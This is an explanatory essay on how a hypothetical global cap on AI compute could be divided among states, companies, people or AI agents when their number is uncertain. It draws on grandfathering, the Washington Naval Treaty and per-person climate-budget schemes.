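# Dividing a shared compute or capability budget among AI actors when their future number is unknown

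## What would be divided, and among whom

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It is one of the three main technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and AI systems have generally become more capable as developers have used more of it. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have therefore proposed limiting the world's AI compute or how fast AI capabilities grow. A worldwide limit would create a shared budget, a fixed total that several actors draw on. Someone would then have to divide the total among states, companies, people or perhaps AI systems themselves, without knowing how many will eventually ask for a share.

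The problem is still hypothetical, because no binding international compute quota exists. The nearest thing in force is US export controls on advanced AI chips. These affect how much compute other countries get, but they are one government's trade rules rather than a negotiated division of compute.

### How to count compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Developers measure a training run, in which a model learns from data, by the total FLOP it takes. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) equates 10²³ FLOP with training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

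FLOP measure work done. Researchers measure how much hardware somebody has in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. In its dataset *AI Chip Owners*, the research group Epoch AI calculates these by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second, so a single chip at full speed would need a little over a year and a half to perform 10²³ of them. Real chips fall short of their peak by amounts that depend on the task, so the H100-equivalent is only a rough measure of useful work.

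Compute is the usual candidate for a budget because datasets, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, which makes them hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that set compute apart. It is detectable, since large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, since governments can deny people access to physical hardware. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That bottleneck already rations compute without any treaty. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called chip production a binding constraint on the buildout in 2026.

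Compute is quantifiable, but an accurate count may not exist. AI companies track the computing power that goes into new models but do not have to publish it, as Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) complain in *AI leaders say they want transparency*. Smuggling makes national figures even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. Inspectors with access to data centers and sales records could presumably count much more accurately than outside researchers, but a budget would need them from the first day, since the opening count may fix everyone's share.

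### Who holds it now

Stanford HAI estimates the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate capacity doubles about every seven months, which matches Emberson's figure in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The total has probably more than doubled since the Stanford HAI estimate. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that some 60 giant data centers, running or under construction in July 2026, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed AI compute. Taken at face value, that implies a world total near 44 million, though the count includes unfinished sites.

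*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts about 75% of AI compute in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. These figures are often repeated, and the first two come from Epoch AI's May 2025 survey of large computing clusters. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated from customs records that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The two surveys count different things, so the lower figure for China does not necessarily mean that its share fell.

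The American share of new compute is rising, however. It reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data by 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The report also shows how much hangs on the unit. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. A quota that counted chips would treat China quite differently from one that counted H100-equivalents. Other recent estimates of the American lead over China run from about seven to one, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), to nine to one, in Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

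There is no equally recent percentage for Europe, but Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic in Indiana.

Ownership by company is almost as lopsided. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. But the companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the most advanced models with them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately, for five leading American developers:

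| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of Stanford HAI's world total. That fits the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The rest of the world total goes to cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and many smaller users.

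These overlaps complicate any division. Giving shares to chip owners would leave OpenAI with almost nothing of its own, dependent on what Microsoft or Oracle chose to rent out. If shares went to users instead, cloud companies would own chips they could not freely lease. National shares would also be hard to assign, because American companies often build data centers abroad, and a treaty would have to say whether those chips count against the host country's share or that of the United States.

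### Compute, capability or risk

Compute is only a proxy for what most advocates of a limit care about, and the budget could in principle be defined in terms of something closer to it.

One alternative is to divide growth in capability. Parrack defines "pacing" as deliberately running the research and development of frontier AI below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. Several heads of AI companies called for something like this in September 2026. Capability is hard to divide because, unlike chips, it does not add up across actors. If two laboratories reach the same level, the world's most advanced AI is no more advanced than if only one had. A capability limit therefore works more naturally as a common ceiling, and the actors would instead divide some input, such as the compute they may use for research, which is Parrack's example of how to pace.

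A fixed amount of compute yields more capability every year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Better methods also let smaller models match larger ones. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. So capability could keep growing under a compute budget that nobody ever raised, and holding capability steady would require repeatedly cutting the budget.

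The other alternative is to budget tolerated risk, the chance of a catastrophe that the world is prepared to accept. If each of *n* developers independently creates a probability *p* of catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *n* × *p* when *p* is small. A world that tolerates 1% a year can allow ten developers about 0.1% each, or twenty about 0.05% each. If the developers' failures have common causes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is lower than the formula gives. Even if risk is the right reason for a budget, nobody can yet measure *p* for a given developer nearly this precisely, whereas an inspector could count compute.

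### Totals that run out and totals that renew

A stock budget is a total that actors can use up only once, such as all the FLOP allowed until 2040. A flow budget, such as a certain number of FLOP per year or of chips in use at any time, renews each period. The difference matters to a latecomer, meaning anyone who appears with a claim after the first division.

Suppose five companies share a stock of 100 units meant to last ten years, and a sixth company appears after five years. Nothing stops the first five from spending early, so they may already have used 90 units, leaving ten for all six to share. Under a flow budget of ten units a year, the first five could have used at most 50 units by then, and the sixth could still get an equal share of the ten units available in each later year.

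Even so, a flow budget does not give the latecomer a fresh start. A model trained in the third year still exists in the sixth, and its developer can run many copies of it, so each year's compute adds to a stock of capability. Risk accumulates too, so a tolerated risk of 0.1% a year comes to nearly 10% over a century.

Growth also complicates a flow budget. If the authorities froze the number of chips in use while the industry wanted to keep doubling it every seven months, the limit would be half of what the industry wanted after seven months and a quarter after fourteen. Each share would quickly become more valuable, and existing holders would lose more by giving up part of theirs to a newcomer.

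### Four kinds of claimant

A claimant is any party counted when the budget is divided. Claimants could be states, companies, people or AI agents, and the number of each is uncertain for different reasons.

The number of states is fairly stable, but the number that would press for a large share could change. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI chip clusters in operation, but Australia was already planning gigawatt-scale projects. Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers. The number of claimants could also fall if mid-sized economies pooled their compute, talent and data in one partnership, as Abecassis and colleagues propose, and then negotiated as a single claimant.

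Companies appear and disappear much faster. SpaceX has bought xAI, turning two claimants into one, and now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI laboratory. Giving each company an equal share would also reward firms for splitting into subsidiaries. The leading Chinese developers, which are not in the table above, would be unlikely to accept a count that left them out.

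The number of people, a little over eight billion, is the best known of the four and changes slowly. It is still an open question whether a division should adjust as the population changes, and whether people not yet born have a claim on a budget that their parents could use up.

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a fair way to allocate resources among them. An agent normally acts for a principal, which may be a person, company or state, so counting both may count the same interest twice. The number of agents also depends on the size of the budget. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a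 model that needs less compute.

### What gives way when the number changes

If a fixed total budget *B* is divided equally among *n* actors, each gets *B*/*n*. With a budget of 20 million H100-equivalents, five actors would get 4 million each. If there turn out to be ten, each would get 2 million.

The other approach is a per-actor limit, which sets a ceiling *c* on each actor or each training run but no ceiling on the total. If *c* is 4 million, five actors at their limits use 20 million, as before. Ten actors at their limits use 40 million, twice what the planners had in mind, because each actor's allowance stays the same as more actors join.

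An unexpected claimant therefore always leaves someone worse off. With a fixed total, the other claimants get less, or the newcomer goes without if they refuse to make room. With a per-actor limit, the total grows, which increases the risk to everyone exposed to whatever a cap on the total was supposed to prevent. Which is worse depends on the source of the danger. If it comes from a single very large training run, a per-actor limit may be enough, and the number of actors matters much less. If it comes from the overall speed of AI progress, or from many small risks that add up, a limit that lets the total double has failed.

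Planners who choose a fixed total can hold back part of the budget as a reserve for latecomers. They can also issue shares as permits to own or use a stated amount of compute. An authority may give away or sell these permits, and holders may be free to trade them. Even with a reserve or permits, planners must still decide how large each share should be.

Shares of the budget *B* can be unequal. Each claimant gets *B* × *w*/*W*, where *w* is its weight and *W* is the sum of all the weights. A per-person division weights each state by its population. A holdings-based division, or grandfathering, weights each claimant by what it already has or uses. Both need a base year, the year whose figures fix the weights. When a latecomer of weight *v* joins and the planners recalculate, everyone else's share shrinks to *W*/(*W* + *v*) of what it was. Under a per-person division, a populous country that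 joins late reduces the other shares considerably. Under a holdings-based division, a latecomer that had no chips in the base year has a weight of zero, so it gets nothing and the other shares stay the same.

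## Shares based on what each actor already has

The simplest way to divide a compute budget is a holdings-based division, which keeps each actor's current share. It disrupts existing investment least. Companies can keep running most of the data centers they have built, whereas an equal split among states would leave some of the largest idle and give quotas to countries with no chips to use them on. A holdings-based division also offers good terms to the actors who could block an agreement. The United States holds roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute, and under a proportional cut it would give up the same fraction of its compute as everyone else.

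Dividing shares by existing holdings also means that negotiators only have to agree on a count, rather than on what is fair. Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, relied on this when he proposed fixed ratios between the great powers' battle fleets in 1921. In a telegram, the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that the United States had started from existing naval strength because the only alternatives were to stop there or to go on competing. He argued that a ratio based on "general assumptions of national needs" would lead straight back to competition. Experts can measure tonnage, but there is no agreed way to settle a government's claim that it needs more ships.

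Hughes argued that December that a country gains nothing by winning a better ratio if richer rivals then outbuild it, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. So a smaller holder should compare its frozen share with the share it would have after several more years of unrestricted building. For China, that might be an argument for freezing the ratio now, since the American share of new compute has been rising. A government that expects to catch up would conclude that it should not freeze the ratio yet.

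### The formula, and growth limits that amount to it

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, take the grandfathering formula from emissions trading:

*A* = γ × *H*

An actor's allowance is *A* = γ*H*, where *H* is its past use and γ is a reduction factor between 0 and 1. Suppose three holders have 12, 6 and 2 million H100-equivalents, or 20 million in all, and the budget is 16 million. Then γ is 16/20, or 0.8, and the allowances are 9.6, 4.8 and 1.6 million. Each holder gives up a fifth, and the ratio between them stays at 6:3:1.

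An equal percentage limit on everyone's growth has the same effect, even though it isn't stated as a ratio. If the three holders may each grow by up to 10% a year and all reach the limit, they will have 13.2, 6.6 and 2.2 million after the first year. The ratio is still 6:3:1, but the gap between the largest and the smallest has widened from 10 million to 11 million. In the formula, this limit corresponds to a γ of 1.1.

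A smaller holder can catch up only if a larger one grows more slowly than the limit allows. If China started with a seventh of the American total and grew by 10% a year, it would need about 20 years to catch up even if the United States added no compute. An actor that starts with no compute would stay at zero under a percentage limit, because any percentage of zero is zero.

### Building up before the count

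Anyone who expects a holdings-based division has a reason to buy chips before the base year. Suppose the smallest of the three holders doubles its stock from 2 to 4 million just before the count, while the budget stays at 16 million. Its allowance rises from 1.6 to 2.9 million, and the other two allowances shrink. If the other two holders also double their stocks, γ falls to 0.4 and all three return to their original allowances. They have paid for twice as many chips and must switch off 60% of them instead of 20%.

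Small holders have the stronger motive to add chips before holdings are counted. With a fixed total, one extra chip in the base year adds about γ × (1 − *s*) chips to a holder's allowance, where *s* is its existing share of all holdings. In the example, that is 0.72 of a chip for the smallest holder and 0.32 for the largest. A limit meant to slow AI down could therefore speed up construction until the count.

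The obvious remedy for stockpiling is to count holdings as of a past date, before anyone knew the count would matter. But past holdings are hard to reconstruct, especially when some of the chips were smuggled. Counting smuggled chips would give their buyers a quota for them, while excluding them would credit China with perhaps a third less than it actually has, which would give it a good reason to hide the rest or refuse the deal.

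The other main defect is that a latecomer with no past use gets nothing, since *A* is zero whenever *H* is. It keeps any chips it owns but loses the right to build any. Australia's gigawatt-scale projects were still only plans in June 2026, so a 2026 base year would leave them without a quota, while a 2029 base year might give the country a substantial one.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

States tried fixed ratios in the Washington Naval Treaty, and a compute treaty might borrow from it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that governments may trust terms with a successful precedent, though precedent would matter less to governments that strongly believed in the risks of AI. One draft AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), cites the naval treaty's table of ships that members had to scrap.

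The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed that treaty in February 1922. It limited their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, and their aircraft carriers. The tonnages come from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922):

| Power | Capital ships it could keep at first | Eventual capital-ship limit | Aircraft-carrier limit |
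|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The first French and Italian figures are in metric tons, which are slightly lighter than the tons in the rest of the table. The capital-ship ratio is usually given as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although the limits actually give France and Italy 1.67. With a few exceptions, the members also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years. The United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17, and the battleship race stopped until the mid-1930s.

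Bargaining also shaped the ratios. Hughes calculated that Japan's existing strength was closer to 5 ships for every 10 American ones, but he offered 6. Many Japanese officers wanted 7. American codebreakers were reading Japan's cables, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio Japan's government would accept. Japan also obtained a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. France did even better. According to Hughes, if France had cut its fleet in proportion to the three largest navies, it would have kept 102,000 tons of capital ships, but it got 175,000.

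The powers also disagreed about which ships already existed. Japan insisted on keeping its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted it to scrap. According to an official statement in the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*, the powers restored the balance by letting the United States finish two ships that were about 90% complete, in exchange for two older ones, and letting Britain build two new ones. Half-built data centers would cause the same kind of dispute, and the stakes would be far higher because some of the world's largest sites are still under construction.

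### Building moved to other ships

Hughes wanted to limit smaller warships in proportion to capital ships. Britain, citing its empire, asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers and offered the United States only 300,000 and Japan 250,000, which reopened the argument about national needs. According to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, the Americans first proposed submarine limits of 90,000 tons each for themselves and Britain and 54,000 for Japan, then 60,000 for each of the two largest navies, but the countries agreed to neither plan.

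The treaty therefore did not limit the numbers of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. It only capped each ship at 10,000 tons and its guns at 8 inches. Navies promptly began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. The main naval powers did not agree on total tonnages for the smaller classes until the London treaty of 1930.

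Algorithms may be the closest thing to an uncovered class for compute. If a quota fixed how many chips each country could have, countries could shift money and talent from getting more chips to using them better, and the ratio of their capabilities could change a lot while the ratio of chips stayed the same.

### Newcomers, and Germany in particular

The treaty contained no procedure for admitting a sixth power. Members could not transfer warships to foreign navies, and any warship they built for an outsider had to be within the size limits for their own. But the treaty did not limit what an outsider could build in its own shipyards.

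The League of Nations tried to close this gap by planning to extend the treaty's principles to states that had not signed (Hansard, 1923). Experts met in Rome in February 1924 and discussed the navies of ten of these states, including Russia, Brazil, Spain and Greece, TIME reported. The Spanish delegate asked for 105,000 tons, was offered 83,000, and withdrew, according to the Hawera & Normanby Star's *Naval Conference* (1924). Russia demanded 400,000 tons, more than Japan's limit for capital ships. None of the ten ever joined the treaty.

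Germany was the most dangerous latecomer. The Treaty of Versailles had left it with six obsolete battleships and no submarines after its defeat in 1918, so a share based on existing holdings would have been very small. By 1935 it was openly rearming. That June, Britain agreed to a German fleet of up to 35% of the British Commonwealth's total tonnage, in an exchange that opens with the UK Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935). This ratio was to be permanent, whatever other powers built. For submarines the figure was 45%, with a right to go up to full parity.

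British negotiators accepted 35% because they expected Germany to build more if they refused, not because of what Germany already held. Britain gave up no ships to offset Germany's share, so the permitted total grew. For capital ships, 35% of Britain's treaty limit was about 184,000 tons, more than France was allowed. Britain had not consulted France, which later cited the Anglo-German agreement as a justification for exceeding its own limit on new battleships. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, when the German fleet was still far below 35%.

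Tying one actor's limit to another's holdings also makes the total harder to cap. Every 100 tons that Britain added entitled Germany to another 35.

### Why Japan left

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* lists "the discontinuance of the ratio system" as a basic aim of Japan's policy. In a statement held in the newspaper archive Papers Past, the government complained that the inferior ratio damaged national prestige and would cause lasting discontent. Japan wanted the same upper limit for every navy instead, set as low as possible.

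Japan should have stayed in the treaty by Hughes's test. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, argued that the ratio mainly restricted the United States, because American industry could outbuild Japan's by far more than five to three. But the ratio had become a symbol of inferiority, and the officers and ultranationalists who resented it were gaining influence in Tokyo. They also had other reasons for wanting a larger fleet, so the ratio alone doesn't explain Japan's withdrawal. Still, the episode suggests that a lower share can become harder to accept over time, even for a country that benefits from it.

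Under the treaty's terms, one member's notice to withdraw ended it for all five at the end of 1936. Japan also walked out of talks on a successor treaty in January 1936, which the U.S. Naval Institute describes as the start of a new naval race.

### Shares that shrink on a schedule

Defenders of holdings-based division can accept this history and reply that existing holdings are only a starting point. Suppose the three allowances in the earlier example shrink by 5% a year. After ten years, their total falls from 16 million H100-equivalents to 9.6 million, which leaves 6.4 million for latecomers. No holder suffers a sudden loss, and because AI chips go out of date within several years, holders could comply largely by replacing fewer of them.

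The Washington treaty worked partly in this way. Britain began with more tonnage than the United States, and the limits were to make the two equal as new ships replaced old ones. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* estimated that they would reach exact parity when the United States finished replacing its older ships. Britain's lead could thus disappear gradually, without further bargaining over each ship.

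Gradually shrinking the holders' shares helps latecomers only if they receive what the holders release. If the authorities retire it instead, the total falls and latecomers still have nothing. The schedule of cuts also needs a final allocation to work toward, such as equal shares or shares by population, and choosing one raises the dispute about fairness that basing shares on existing holdings was supposed to avoid. Gradual cuts give holders time to adjust, but also time to lobby against the later cuts, which will hurt more if demand for compute keeps growing.

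Bornstein and Bedi propose basing shares on current use instead of historical use. They would give each company free allowances for running its models, based on the amount of computation it performs and a common benchmark for energy efficiency. They reject equal allowances as unfair to a company like OpenAI, whose hundreds of millions of users need more computation than those of a small firm. Under their scheme, a new company would earn allowances as it grew, and inefficient companies would have to buy extra ones. But the scheme does not cap output, so each newcomer can add to the total. And if the amount a company uses this year helps set its allowance for the next, it can get a larger allowance by using more.

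A scheme that keeps both the fixed total and the historical shares can still let latecomers buy allowances, or set aside free ones for them, as some emissions schemes have done for new firms. Otherwise latecomers have to wait until the existing holders decide to negotiate, as Britain did after Germany began building warships.

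## Equal shares per person

Dividing the budget equally per person gives every country a quota from the first day, even one that has never owned an AI chip. Advocates argue that without a cap, nobody needs permission to build a data center, and a company that builds more than its neighbors takes nothing from them. Once governments cap the total, a larger quota for one country leaves less for the others. Nigerians have to obey the cap as much as Americans do, for the sake of everyone's safety. Because the right to run a chip under the cap is new, advocates conclude that nobody can have a prior claim to a larger share.

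The rule also works well when the number of actors is unknown. If a state splits in two, the halves divide its quota by population and no other country's share changes. A new company must get its compute from existing national quotas. As long as AI agents, which can be copied, do not count as people, only births add claimants, and demographers can forecast those fairly well. World population growth has slowed from over 2% a year in the mid-20th century to about 1%, as Spears (2021) notes, and demographers do not expect the population ever to double again. The United Nations' 2024 projections put the peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, compared with 8.3 billion now. Even if every newborn had a full claim, an equal share would shrink by about a fifth.

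### From the atmosphere to compute

The argument comes from climate policy. In *Global warming in an unequal world*, Agarwal and Narain (1991) treated the natural sinks that absorb carbon dioxide and methane as a global commons and called for tradable permits to control emissions. They were answering the World Resources Institute, an American research group, which had in effect credited each country with sinks in proportion to its emissions, a holdings-based division. Agarwal and Narain, who worked at the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, instead divided the sinks by population, which made India's emissions look modest and America's excessive.

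The philosopher Peter Singer discussed equal shares in *One World* (2002). In a later essay, *A new world* (BBVA OpenMind), he compares the atmosphere to a cake that eight people must divide, though each would enjoy a quarter of it. Equal slices are the most obviously fair division. Singer considers this rule generous to rich countries because it forgives all their past emissions. By his count, the United States was taking about five times its fair share even under this rule.

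The multiple is much larger for compute. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and, by Epoch AI's latest estimate, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022, which is about 17 times an equal share. If the world capped compute at 20 million H100-equivalents and divided the total by population, the American quota would be about 840,000, half of what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025.

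To give rich countries time to make a cut like that, Aubrey Meyer, who helped found the Global Commons Institute in 1990, proposed a timetable called contraction and convergence. World emissions contract to a safe level, while national allowances converge from their current levels to the same amount per person. Climate Action Network (2021) used 2050 as the convergence date when it compared several ways of sharing a carbon budget.

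A blend of present use and population can be written as

*s* = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *p*

where *h* is a country's share of present use, *p* is its share of population, and *w* is the weight on population, from 0 to 1. Raupach, Davis and colleagues, in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, examined the range between the two endpoints and judged a blend the most viable option. With *w* at one half, the United States would get about 38% of a compute budget and China about 13.5%. Nigeria, if it started from zero, would get 1.5%.

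Convergence raises *w* from 0 to 1. If *w* rose linearly from 2026 to 2050, the American share would fall by 2.8 percentage points a year and would still be about 61% in 2030, when Nigeria would have 0.5%. A slow schedule made sense for carbon because power plants last for decades, but AI chips don't last that long, and the most dangerous period for AI may be over well before 2050. A compute treaty with Meyer's timetable would therefore be close to grandfathering in the years that matter most.

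### Universal basic compute

On the All-In podcast in 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income, with everyone getting an equal slice of the compute of GPT-7, a future model. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research, TechSpot reported. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, Altman reasoned that a unit of such a model might become more valuable than money.

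In July 2025 Altman went beyond sharing one company's product and suggested what he called a "crazy idea", in which part of the world's total AI capacity would be divided equally among everyone on Earth, to use, sell or pool. *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025) summarizes the proposal. Altman measured the shares in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, and spoke of a trillion for each person, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*.

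A trillion tokens per person is far more than present hardware could supply. Processing one token takes roughly two operations for each active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At full speed, 20 million H100-equivalents can perform about 1.3 × 10³⁰ operations a year, or 1.5 × 10²⁰ for each of 8.3 billion people. This is enough for about 760 million tokens per person per year, or two million a day, though real chips would deliver less. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 1,300 years. Two million tokens a day is plenty for someone who asks a chatbot questions, but not for someone who runs a team of agents around the clock.

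Altman has since become vaguer about the form these shares would take. The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that he said in an interview on April 30, 2026 that he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as before. He now favors collective ownership, which could be of compute, company shares or something else. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects that private schemes of this kind risk replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on a corporation. The objection applies most clearly to Altman's 2024 version, since a share of GPT-7 has value only as long as OpenAI honors it.

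The "Token Floor", proposed in Tech Policy Press, would give people in the United States a monthly allocation to spend with any certified AI provider, paid for by a charge on the largest developers or from existing funds for broadband access. In May 2026, Malta agreed with OpenAI that every citizen who completes a short course gets a free year of ChatGPT Plus, according to Kancelaria Skarbiec's *Access to Artificial Intelligence as an Economic Advantage*.

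Both schemes guarantee a minimum without fixing the total, so nobody loses compute when another person joins. If the total were fixed, the guaranteed minimum would come out of the budget first, and only the remainder would be available for training new models or for heavy users.

Poor countries could also get fairer access without quotas. A 2024 policy brief from T20 Brasil, part of the think-tank network that advises the G20 governments, shares Agarwal and Narain's complaint that a few actors make decisions that affect everyone. It recommends competition policy, open software and shared regional facilities, and does not ask for shares by population. It also opposes remote monitoring or shutdown of chips without countries' agreement, which it sees as a threat to sovereignty. That objection would complicate a per-person quota, which somebody has to enforce. But the brief accepts remote verification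 for narrow, high-risk purposes where countries agree on it, so a treaty that its members had negotiated as equals might be acceptable.

### Shares for governments, for citizens, or of the money

The simplest way to give equal shares per person is to give each government a quota in proportion to its population. This requires fewer than 200 accounts, but a government need not pass anything on to its people, and could use the whole quota for surveillance. Giving the quota directly to citizens would prevent that, but it would require billions of accounts and some way to prove that each one belongs to a living person. With a budget of 20 million H100-equivalents, there would be one H100-equivalent for every 415 people, so most people would have to pool their shares or lease them to somebody with a data center.

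The third version leaves the compute with whoever pays for it and divides only the revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares this with universal basic capital, under which everyone owns part of the capital itself. Epoch AI's examples of such capital are shares in an index fund or in AI companies. Growiec and colleagues analyze a plan in which states sell permits to build compute and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. They find this plan equivalent to taxing capital and handing out a basic income.

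A permit fee and universal basic capital can pay people the same amount at first. Suppose one person in a town of ten owns all 100 chips, and each chip earns $1,000 a year. A permit fee that takes 40% of these earnings raises $40,000 a year, or $4,000 for each resident. If the town instead transferred 40 of the chips, four to each resident, each would also get $4,000 a year. But the original owner would still control all 100 chips under the permit fee, and only 64 under universal basic capital, including the four received as a resident.

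Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by variance. In their model, once AI can perform all essential tasks, nearly all income goes to physical capital such as compute and robots. The inequality of people's incomes then depends on

(1 − *τ*)² × *σ*²

where *σ*² is the variance of earnings from capital and *τ* is the rate at which the state taxes them. A rate of 40% cuts the variance of incomes to 0.6², or 36%, of what it was. Distributing 40% of the capital equally has the same effect on incomes, and it reduces the variance of ownership by as much, which the permit scheme leaves unchanged.

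Whether residents own chips or receive a dividend matters because a dividend needs continuing political support. If the number of chips in the town doubles, residents who own some automatically earn more, while a dividend fixed at $4,000 stays the same. The dividend can be tied to permit revenue, but Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for basic income to grow more slowly than their profits. But permits are harder to evade than a tax on existing chips, because the state sells the permits before anyone builds.

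Growiec and colleagues also warn that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate holdings of basic capital, or the policy would stop reducing inequality. Altman wants people to be able to sell their shares. The two positions are compatible if people may sell each year's compute but not their right to future compute. A poor family could then raise cash every year without giving up its claim. If families could sell the permanent right, wealthy buyers would probably collect most of the rights within a generation, and many children would be born without a share because their parents had sold it.

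A revenue share also has to specify whose revenue is divided and among whom. If the United States sold permits for American data centers and paid the dividend to Americans, Nigerians would get nothing. A worldwide dividend would need either a common authority to collect the money or large payments between governments.

### Which year's population

Changing the base year shifts a lot of compute between states. The table uses the medium scenario of the UN's 2024 projections, in which the world population is 8.30 billion in 2026, 9.66 billion in 2050 and 10.18 billion in 2100. Each share is the country's population divided by the world's.

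| Country | Base year 2026 | Base year 2050 | Base year 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% (1,477 million people) | 17.4% (1,680 million) | 14.8% (1,505 million) |
| China | 17.0% (1,413 million) | 13.0% (1,260 million) | 6.2% (633 million) |
| Nigeria | 2.9% (242 million) | 3.7% (359 million) | 4.7% (477 million) |
| United States | 4.2% (349 million) | 3.9% (381 million) | 4.1% (421 million) |
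| All others | 58.1% | 61.9% | 70.2% |

India and China get their largest shares if the base year is 2026, and Nigeria if it is 2100. China has by far the most at stake. Out of a budget of 20 million H100-equivalents, it would get 3.4 million with a 2026 base year and 1.2 million with a 2100 one. India will have slightly more people in 2100 than today, but its share also falls because other countries are growing faster. The American share hardly changes, so the United States could concede the choice of base year in return for something else.

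Some authors want to base quotas on population in a fixed year so that governments cannot enlarge their quotas by having more people. Singer gave this reason in *One World*. The strength of the incentive depends on the price of compute. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, one that runs all year earns about $17,500, or $42 for each of the 415 people who share it, and no government would try to raise the birth rate for that amount. A tight cap could make compute far scarcer, though, and at a hundred times the price each additional citizen would bring in $4,200 a year, several times the average income in Nigeria. Even then, overcounting would be easier than raising the birth rate. Nigeria's states already argue over census results because federal money partly depends on them, and Lagos rejected its own figure from the 2006 census as too low.

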